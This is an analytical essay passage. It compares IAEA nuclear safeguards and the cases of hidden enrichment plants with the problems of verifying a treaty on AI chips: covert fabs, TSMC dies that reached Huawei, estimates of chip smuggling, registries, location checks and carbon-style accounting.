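Safeguards start with the operator's records of all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays in each part of the plant. The state sends these records to the IAEA, and inspectors check them by weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. About once a year the operator takes a full inventory, which the inspectors compare with the records. The inventory and the records rarely match exactly, because every instrument has some error.

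Measuring everything on every visit would take too long, so inspectors put seals on containers, valves and doors. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the container since the last visit. Cameras record what happens between visits, and some send their data straight to the IAEA.

At an enrichment plant, a state could remove uranium, enrich extra undeclared uranium, or enrich to a higher level than it declared. Uranium accounts are most useful for detecting removal. To catch the other two, inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice and wipe surfaces with cloths. The cloths pick up particles too small to see, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle. In January 2023, inspectors arrived unannounced at Fordow, an Iranian plant inside a mountain, and found that the operator had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling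 them. Their samples contained particles enriched to 83.7%. Iran, which had declared a maximum of 60%, blamed unintended fluctuations.

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) cites agency figures of nearly 3,000 field verifications and nearly 1,000 samples for 2025. For 2023, the IAEA reported 848 safeguards staff, a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in extra contributions. An IAEA publication from a few years ago counted about 275 regularly deployed inspectors among some 870 employees.

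Safeguards funding in 2023 came to about €139,000 for each of the 1,367 facilities and other locations under safeguards, though enrichment and reprocessing plants get far more attention than a typical site. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets. It lists more effective and efficient safeguards for enrichment plants among 17 top priorities that need outside support.

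### When a plant is too big to measure

At very large plants, the measurement uncertainty can exceed the amount of material needed for a bomb, and more visits do not solve this problem. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of spent fuel is plutonium, so the plant would separate about 8,000 kg of it a year. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1% for plutonium at reprocessing plants, which here means 80 kg. That is ten times what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity", 8 kg, which is roughly what a state would need for one bomb.

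That 1% is a standard deviation, so the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger. If they want a 95% chance of noticing a loss and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 standard deviations.

| Spent fuel a year | Plutonium a year | Uncertainty at 1% | Smallest loss reliably detected | Uncertainty needed to detect 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
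| 90 tonnes | 900 kg | 9 kg | 30 kg | 0.27% |
| 800 tonnes | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg | 0.03% |

*Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reached a similar conclusion before Rokkasho was finished. It found that ordinary accounting could not guarantee detecting the diversion of one bomb's worth of material a year at plants handling much more than about 100 tonnes of fuel. Japan's older plant at Tokai, with a capacity of about 90 tonnes, might meet the standard, depending on the details of its accounts.

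One remedy is to draw up the accounts more often. In a month, Rokkasho would handle about 667 kg of plutonium, so a 1% error would be only 6.7 kg, and a sudden large removal would be much easier to notice. Monthly accounts help less against slow theft, because a state that took 6 kg a month would have 72 kg after a year. If the monthly errors are random, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty for the year falls to about 23 kg. But if they all come from the same badly calibrated instrument, they add up to 80 kg again. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that even this method could reveal the loss of a single bomb's worth.

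These errors occur in practice. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that the Tokai plant's accounts were short by 206 kg of plutonium over about 25 years. It later explained most of the gap by revising its estimates of how much plutonium had been in the fuel and how much had gone into waste. In 2005 the operator of the THORP plant at Sellafield in England discovered that a broken pipe had leaked dissolved fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium, probably over several months. The liquid had collected on the floor of a sealed room, so no plutonium had left the plant.

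Physical barriers, such as the sealed room, can also supplement accounting. Reprocessing plants have thick walls and few exits, which inspectors can examine during construction and then monitor with cameras and radiation detectors. In the Rokkasho example, accounting alone has about a 6% chance of exposing the loss of 8 kg, hardly more than the chance of a false alarm. If monitoring the exits had an independent 80% chance of detecting the loss, a figure invented for illustration, the two together would have about an 81% chance. The Office of Technology Assessment says that surveillance makes an important contribution, but one that is hard to quantify.

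Chips are easier to account for than plutonium. The plutonium in a reprocessing plant is dissolved in liquid, whereas chips are separate objects that inspectors can count. A fab's operator could deceive inspectors about how many chips work, but if inspectors tracked every wafer and every rejected chip, the fab's size would not cause an unavoidable accounting error, as Rokkasho's does.

### The plants that inspectors did not know about

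The Office of Technology Assessment judged that finding undeclared plants was probably more important than making small improvements to safeguards at declared ones. It added that declared plants still need good safeguards, or states would divert material from them. The table shows the main cases of hidden enrichment.

| State | What it hid | Roughly how long | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Enrichment at Tarmiya and other sites | Most of the 1980s, until 1991 | Inspections after a lost war, and a defector |
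| Iran | Natanz, while under construction | About two years, until 2002 | An exile group |
| Iran | Fordow, while under construction | Two to three years, until 2009 | Foreign intelligence agencies |
| North Korea | A centrifuge hall at Yongbyon | About 18 months, until 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors |
| North Korea | A suspected plant at Kangson | Possibly 15 years, until 2018 | Intelligence reports and satellite images |

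**Iraq.** IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists did secret weapons work in other buildings on the site. The scientists enriched uranium mainly with large magnets, a method foreign experts considered obsolete. The plant at Tarmiya was big and visible from above, but analysts did not recognise its purpose. Its electricity came by underground cable from a substation several kilometres away. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In June they photographed trucks carrying away the magnet equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq still concealed the purpose of its main centrifuge centre, at Rashdiya, until 1995.

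An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors first visited in February 2003. Iran argued that it had not yet needed to declare the plant, because the safeguards rules it was then under required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It had no such excuse for Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop where it had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium. Iran renovated the workshop before letting inspectors take samples in 2003, but they still found enriched uranium particles.

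In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Fordow. Their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for some time. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently after learning that others knew. Outsiders exposed both Natanz and Fordow before either plant had started enriching uranium.

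**North Korea.** Sampling worked well at a plant that inspectors could enter. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion, but IAEA samples indicated that it had done so several times. Enrichment was much harder to detect. North Korea expelled the inspectors from Yongbyon in April 2009, and in November 2010 it showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that officials said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in a building that inspectors had known as part of a fuel factory. North Korea could hardly have developed, built and installed so many machines in 18 months without earlier work somewhere else, possibly at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

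None of the five first became public through routine visits to declared plants. The visits may still have helped by forcing states to build separate plants that others could discover. The list leaves out any secret plant that nobody has found. In the detection formula, q was low for these governments because they knew inspectors would watch the declared plants.

### How enrichment became easier to hide

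Early enrichment plants, which used gaseous diffusion, were enormous. Pumps push uranium gas through porous barriers, and molecules containing uranium-235 pass through slightly more easily. Each pass enriches the gas very little, so a plant needs many stages and a lot of power. The main building of the first large American plant, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was about 800 metres long. France's diffusion plant at Tricastin used the output of up to three nuclear reactors.

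Centrifuges do the same work with far less electricity. The French plant that replaced the one at Tricastin uses about a fiftieth as much. Operators can also start with a small centrifuge plant and add more of the same machine later. A few thousand centrifuges fit in an ordinary factory hall or a tunnel, and their power demand would not stand out in an industrial area.

A small diffusion plant could be hidden. Argentina secretly built one at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and surprised foreign governments by announcing it in November 1983, about five years after work began. But the power supply of a large diffusion plant would be very hard to conceal, whereas a centrifuge plant of similar capacity might avoid attention.

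Centrifuges also made it harder to control enrichment through suppliers. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them to build its own plant. From the 1980s his network sold designs and parts to Iran, and later to Libya and North Korea. It had parts made in Malaysia and other countries and shipped them through middlemen in Dubai. Factory managers in Malaysia said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

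In October 2003 American and allied officials diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. The particles found in Iran also helped investigators trace the network, because many had come from used Pakistani equipment.

Khan's customers could get around the established enrichment companies without buying a whole plant, because many engineering firms could make the individual parts. Iran and North Korea then learned to make centrifuges themselves, so watching imports became less useful.

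### What the Additional Protocol changed

After Iraq, the IAEA's members agreed on the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets the agency look beyond declared nuclear material. It requires a state to report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also take environmental samples in more places.

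In 2004, months after its Additional Protocol took effect, South Korea disclosed that government scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. Iran was applying the protocol voluntarily when inspectors took samples in 2019 and 2020 at places it had never declared. In 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three such locations. Samples can reveal activity years later, but only if someone first suspects the right place.

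According to the IAEA, 144 states had the protocol in force by June 2025. For each country, agency staff now work out how the government might obtain weapon material, including through undeclared plants, and concentrate on the shorter and more sensitive routes. They compare trade data, satellite images and open publications with what the government has declared. The agency bought more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025, up from 1,768 in 2023.

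Establishing that a country has no secret plants takes much longer than checking its declared ones. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both full safeguards and the protocol that year. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them was in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material and was still checking for anything undeclared.

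The protocol is also voluntary. Of the 20 listed enrichment plants in 2023, 12 were in Argentina, Brazil and Iran, where the protocol was not in force. Argentina and Brazil do inspect each other's plants through a joint agency, which reduces the concern there. North Korea has never had the protocol in force.

### Iran at the end of 2026

Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. Inspectors have had no access since then to the workshops where it makes and assembles centrifuges, so nobody outside Iran knows how many it has. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear activities until Iran applies the protocol again.

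Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. In September Iran agreed to procedures for their return, but in November it declared the agreement terminated. American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026. In June the United States and Iran reached an interim agreement that raised hopes of access, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the agreement required inspections, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said Iran had no plans to allow them.

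By November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed plants. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that in the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. The bombing had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, about ten times the amount the agency treats as significant.

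Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025 and said it was at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Although the plant is declared, the agency still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

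Satellite images are a limited substitute for inspections. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

Iran blames the attacks for the loss of inspections. Its ambassador to the agency said that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. A government that expects to be bombed has a reason to keep the locations of its plants secret, though Iran's position is also self-serving, since inspections would reveal what happened to its uranium. China might similarly worry that a list of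 its fabs would expose them to attack, as well as to American sanctions.

### What it would take to hide a fab

An advanced fab is more like a diffusion plant than a centrifuge plant. The fab figures in the table are for TSMC's first fab in Arizona.

| | Large diffusion plant | Small centrifuge plant | Advanced fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Up to hundreds of metres long | An ordinary factory hall or a tunnel | A campus with very large cleanrooms |
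| Power | Up to three reactors' output | A few megawatts at most | About 200 megawatts at peak |
| Water | Large amounts for cooling | Little | About 18,000 cubic metres a day before recycling |
| Staff | Thousands | Probably hundreds at most | About 3,000 |
| Equipment | Specialised pumps and barriers | Parts that many engineering firms can make | Hundreds of complex machines, many from a few suppliers |
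| Servicing | Mainly the operator's staff | Mainly the operator's staff | Often the suppliers' engineers |

A covert fab could be smaller than TSMC's. If it processed only 1,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large processors, and 30% of the processors worked, it would still make 216,000 usable chips a year. That is enough to matter under an agreement that requires owners to declare clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s.

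A fab is harder to shrink than a centrifuge plant. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps on many different kinds of machine, so even a small production line needs at least one of each. Rapidus, a Japanese company that wants to make leading-edge chips, said in 2025 that it had connected more than 200 machines at its new plant to begin making prototypes. A state could use less power and water by making fewer chips, but it would still need most of the tools and expertise.

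The machines are also hard to obtain and run without anyone noticing. One EUV machine weighs about as much as a large airliner, and ASML ships it in around 40 freight containers. ASML engineers install it, and the customer needs spare parts and specialist help for years. In October 2022, when American rules restricted support for advanced Chinese fabs, US equipment companies withdrew staff from the memory maker YMTC. Their presence until then suggests that fabs depend heavily on outside help. Former employees can also reveal a plant, and a fab has more of them than a centrifuge hall does.

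DUV equipment is the weaker point. China has bought so many of these machines that it accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024. A state could move some from an ordinary fab to a secret one, or replace them with domestic machines. Inspectors would need to check where existing machines are as well as count new deliveries.

A hidden fab would also need memory, packaging and materials. If a state needed four secret plants, and each had an independent 80% chance of staying hidden, the chance of all four staying hidden would be 41%. The state could improve those odds by diverting memory and packaging from declared factories, but inspectors there might notice.

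Uranium inspectors have one advantage that fab inspectors would lack. Enriched uranium does not occur in nature, so a few particles wiped up with a cloth can be strong evidence of secret work. Monitoring stations can measure the fluorine-containing gases that fabs release into the air, but display factories release them too, and aluminium smelters emit some of them. The best physical evidence of a secret fab would be one of its chips, but a government could keep those inside its own data centres.

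### Undisclosed fabs in China

Reports about Huawei offer some evidence on whether outsiders can find fabs that their owners do not publicise. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, that Huawei was building a secret network of fabs under other companies' names. The association said Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building at least three more. American suppliers might therefore sell equipment to Huawei without knowing it. In 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three chip plants in Shenzhen that it linked to Huawei.

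The plants were large buildings in a major city, and their owners apparently tried to hide Huawei's role more than the buildings. Outsiders identified them within a few years, before some were in full production. This is encouraging for anyone compiling a list of fabs, but it doesn't show whether a state could hide a fab from treaty inspectors. A state breaking a treaty might try much harder to conceal a plant than Huawei did to avoid export controls. It is also unknown how many other plants the journalists missed.

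A more likely way to cheat is to make forbidden chips in a known fab. In July 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Bitcoin-mining processor and found that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made it with a much more advanced process than it had announced. The chips had apparently been on sale for about a year. Outsiders knew about SMIC's plants, but they learned what one of them could make only because a customer sold the chips. Analysts had faced a similar problem at Tarmiya, where they could see the building but did not know its purpose.

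The consultancy TrendForce counted 44 operating wafer fabs in China around the end of 2023, and 22 under construction. Most make older kinds of chips, but inspectors looking for a disguised AI chip line would need to look inside many of them. An organisation much smaller than the IAEA's safeguards department could visit all 66 every year, which would be far easier than searching every large industrial building in the country. China would have to admit inspectors to fabs that make no AI chips, much as the Additional Protocol gives IAEA inspectors access to places that hold no nuclear material.

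For now, an advanced fab seems much less likely than a centrifuge plant to remain completely hidden, mainly because of the tools it needs. Developing those tools in secret may be easier than hiding a fab. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, including former ASML employees, had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The prototype filled almost a whole factory floor and had been running for months before the public learned of it.

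## What happens to AI chips after they leave the factory

Even if inspectors found every fab, they would check only new chips. The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants left governments worrying about the uranium those plants had already enriched. Chips raise a similar worry, because customers already own millions of them.

### Three goods after the sale

Nearly all the CFCs that factories make eventually reach the air, so the Montreal Protocol could limit the damage by limiting production. It does not require countries to track CFCs after a company sells them, except across borders, and the main drawback of this was the black market of the 1990s.

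Enriched uranium stays in the IAEA's accounts after it leaves the plant, because the fuel factory that receives it must also report the delivery. Reactors use up much of the uranium-235 within a few years, but the spent fuel contains plutonium, so inspectors keep counting and sealing it. This works partly because there are only hundreds of recipients.

An AI chip can work for several years wherever its owner has power and cooling, and the owner can sell it at any time. Like uranium, it remains useful after the sale, but outsiders know little about where it goes, much as with CFCs. Owners can also combine chips from many places into one large cluster.

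### How much has already been sold

The most detailed public count is *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts different chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their peak calculating speed with that of Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. For most chip models, the true number of chips could differ from the estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The firmest figures come from Nvidia, which disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025.

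By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and about 16 million of them were running, according to Epoch AI. The total sold had tripled in a year, so about 13 million were new in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that trend holds through 2026, companies will add about 33 million H100-equivalents that year, bringing the total to about 53 million.

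The trend gives a world total equivalent to about 33 million H100s in mid-2026, which may be too low. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 very large data centres had the equivalent of 12 million H100s in July 2026, or about 27% of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million. The comparison is rough, since some of the sites were still under construction.

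Inspectors who arrived at the fabs in January 2027 would have seen none of the 53 million chips. The table shows what share of all chips ever sold they would still have missed at later dates, depending on what the fabs did next. It does not account for chips that wear out.

| Chip output from January 2027 | Share never seen, after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 39% | 6% |
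| Stays at the 2026 level | 62% | 35% |
| Falls to half the 2026 level | 76% | 52% |
| Stops | 100% | 100% |

The stricter the limit on new chips, the longer old chips make up most of the stock. If output kept growing, inspectors could almost ignore the old stock after three years. A complete halt is the easiest rule to check at a fab, but it would mean that inspectors had not seen any of the working chips being made. This problem would shrink as old chips failed and became outdated, but that would take years.

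Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Because a handful of companies own most of the existing computing power, an agreement could start with their declarations, which inspectors could compare with the chipmakers' sales records.

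The other 29% is harder to track. It came to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for some 360,000 clusters at the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s. Inspectors monitoring only the largest training runs could leave most small owners alone, but the draft's much lower threshold would require inspectors to find those owners.

### The TSMC chips in Huawei's processors

A plant's owner may not know where its new chips are going. In autumn 2024 TechInsights, the Canadian firm that had identified SMIC's advanced process two years earlier, took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor sold by Huawei. It found a die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, that TSMC had made. Huawei is on the US Entity List, so TSMC would have needed a licence to supply it. Evertiq reports that TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments.

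The die matched a design that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denies any involvement in the Huawei case and says it gave TSMC evidence to support this, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American research institute RAND, put the number of matching dies at nearly 3 million over several years, and the South China Morning Post reports that they probably ended up with Huawei. Government officials gave CSIS a lower figure, saying Huawei had more than 2 million of the dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

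Epoch AI counts 100,000 Ascend 910B processors as about 35,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 2 to 3 million dies would provide about 0.7 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, if Huawei could turn all of them into working processors. Huawei was still using such dies a year later. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found them in several samples of the next model, the Ascend 910C.

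TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI-capable chips of the 7-nanometre generation or newer to China, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, as Verdict notes.

The possible fine of $1 billion or more is based on a rule allowing penalties of up to twice the value of an unauthorised sale. When Reuters reported it in April 2025, the department had taken no official action against TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. The department had apparently still not imposed the fine by February 2026, when the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over sales to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million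 Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) ranks this as the second-highest penalty the department's export control bureau has imposed. The highest appears to have been the $300 million that Seagate paid in 2023 for shipping hard drives to Huawei.

Despite its dominance, TSMC supplied millions of dies that reached a company it could not legally serve. It knew how many it had made and that Sophgo had ordered them, but apparently not who would use them. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee* reports that the company has since warned it cannot guarantee where its chips end up. Inspectors at the fab could have counted every die correctly and still recorded Sophgo as the destination.

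Having a dominant producer was more useful after the discovery than before it. Once TechInsights had identified the die, TSMC could search its records for every wafer of that design, and a single US government order could stop similar shipments. If there had been twenty competing foundries, investigators would have had to ask each one.

### How many finished chips reached China

Huawei obtained parts for its own processors. Most of the other known breaches involve finished Nvidia chips, and three groups of analysts have estimated how many of these reached China.

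Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first detailed estimate for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They combined press reports with a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised quantities implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS (2025) describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, then projected the estimate to 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs such figures to know whether companies are getting around its rules.

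Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of diverted chips in two ways. One estimate starts with chips that investigators say left legitimate sales channels, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each one handles. The first gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000.

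| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based much of its market estimate on the CNAS model. An error in the assumed number of sellers could affect all three.

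The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips, with a median of 25%. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, a hypothetical figure that is about half of what investigators allege. The total smuggled would be about 190,000 if investigators detected 80% of the trade, 600,000 if they detected 25%, and 1.5 million if they detected 10%.

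The median estimate of the leak is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. A leak of that size could be tolerable under an agreement that depended mainly on a reliable world total, but not under one that set a separate limit for each country. Epoch AI's list of cases does not include the TSMC dies, which could add at least as much computing power again.

In the largest prosecution over diverted AI chips, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that these held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth of servers as reaching China, in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the chips did. A smaller case, against the company Hao Global, led to a plea deal over 1,776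 H100s.

Journalists, rather than prosecutors, raised questions about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. The IAEA checks nuclear material in much the same way, but Megaspeed's gap was 37%, far more than the roughly 1% that the IAEA attributes to measurement error at a reprocessing plant.

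The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. A few large operations may account for most of the trade, or smaller ones may rarely attract attention, in which case the list is a poor guide to the trade as a whole.

Smuggled chips would be easier to detect under a treaty that China had joined. Selling them is legal inside China, so Chinese officials have had no reason to look for them. A treaty could require China to declare all its chips, including smuggled ones. The owners of smuggled chips, like the owners of China's fabs, would probably want a promise that the United States would not use the data against them.

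### Registries and custody records

Sastry and colleagues discussed an international registry that would give each AI chip an identification number and record its owner and location. Monitoring at fabs and packaging plants would supply the first entry, and owners would then report whenever they sold, moved or destroyed a chip.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips on the list instead of finding every one. If an owner declares 10,000 chips and 5% are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, inspectors need to check about 300 for the same chance. At Megaspeed, if the 50,000 processors were absent, looking for ten chips chosen at random from the list would have had a 99% chance of revealing that at least one was missing.

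Such samples test only the chips on the list. If a maker never registers a chip, comparing the owner's declaration with the registry won't reveal that the chip has been left out, so a registry still depends on honest counts at the fab. It would also have to cover the 53 million H100-equivalents already sold, and nobody has a complete list of those.

Chain-of-custody records would add each chip's history. The seller and the buyer would both confirm every handover, so if a chip disappeared, inspectors would know who had it last. In the TSMC case, the records would have led inspectors to Sophgo, and they could have asked to see the dies or a record of their sale, possibly years before TechInsights opened a Huawei processor.

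Neither idea needs new technology, as manufacturers already track valuable stock. The difficulty is getting every owner and reseller to take part. A registry run by one government would also show that government where its rivals keep their computing power, which could be as unwelcome as a list of fabs.

### Location checks

A location check would test part of the registry remotely. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored on the chip. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the signals travelled at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server. Network delays make this limit less precise, but they cannot make a distant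 chip appear close.

A location check could distinguish a data centre in Malaysia from one in northern China, but not two neighbouring buildings. It also does not show who is using the chip. Epoch AI notes that current American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power in foreign data centres. A location check would show those chips where they should be. A missing reply is hard to interpret because the chip may have been moved, broken or switched off, and someone would have to visit to find out.

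Companies and lawmakers disagree about whether the technology is ready. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require such measures, said in May 2025 that the technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could track its chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

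Knowing that location checks are feasible is not enough to judge how much they would help. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) introduces a study of that question by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Tavenner also notes that American policymakers increasingly favour the checks as a way to detect smuggling.

As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act. Negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence bill, and they expected to release that bill's final text in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee approved in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The department could choose location signals, periodic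 audits or another method, and would not have to use more than one.

Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for a visit. This is a good objection, since the IAEA discovered the altered centrifuges at Fordow during an unannounced inspection. The text also seems to omit chips that stay where they are, including those already abroad and all chips sold within the United States.

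That may be reasonable for a law against smuggling, but a treaty would need much more. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and China would want outsiders to check those chips too. If the bill became law in December 2026 and the department used its full year, companies would by then have sold about 137 million H100-equivalents on the current trend, and no law would require anyone to prove where most of them are.

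## Whether millions of emitters are really harder to check

AI chips are hard to track after a sale because so many different owners could hold them. Carbon dioxide, with its huge number of small sources, is the usual extreme example of this problem. Yet national figures for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels are better than those for any other major greenhouse gas, so having many sources does not make emissions impossible to check.

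### Counting the carbon in fuel

Hardly anyone measures carbon dioxide at an exhaust pipe. Government statisticians calculate it from fuel records, an example of what Greene calls indirect monitoring. When fuel burns, each carbon atom joins two oxygen atoms, and the resulting molecule weighs 44/12 as much as the carbon alone. The calculation is therefore

fuel burned × share of the fuel that is carbon × 44/12

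Suppose a country mines 100 million tonnes of coal, imports 20 million, exports 30 million and adds 5 million to its stockpiles. It must have burned about 85 million tonnes. If the coal is 60% carbon, burning it released about 187 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Montreal Protocol calculates a country's CFC consumption in nearly the same way. Statisticians also leave out fuel that nobody burns, such as the oil in road tar, much as the Protocol leaves out feedstocks.

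The method works because burning a given amount of a fuel releases the same amount of carbon anywhere and at any time. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, call this an "almost perfect correspondence" between what goes in and what comes out. A badly tuned engine makes more soot, but it cannot release carbon that was not in the fuel. Statisticians do need to know which fuel was burned, because anthracite releases about 11% more carbon dioxide than bituminous coal for the same amount of energy.

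Emissions of other greenhouse gases are harder to calculate. The table gives world emissions for 2019, taken from the 2022 report on mitigation by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Source | Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide or equivalent | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry | 35–41 | ±8% |
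| Methane | 7.8–14.2 | ±30% |
| Nitrous oxide | 1.1–4.3 | ±60% |
| Carbon dioxide from land use, mainly clearing forest | 2–11.2 | ±70% |

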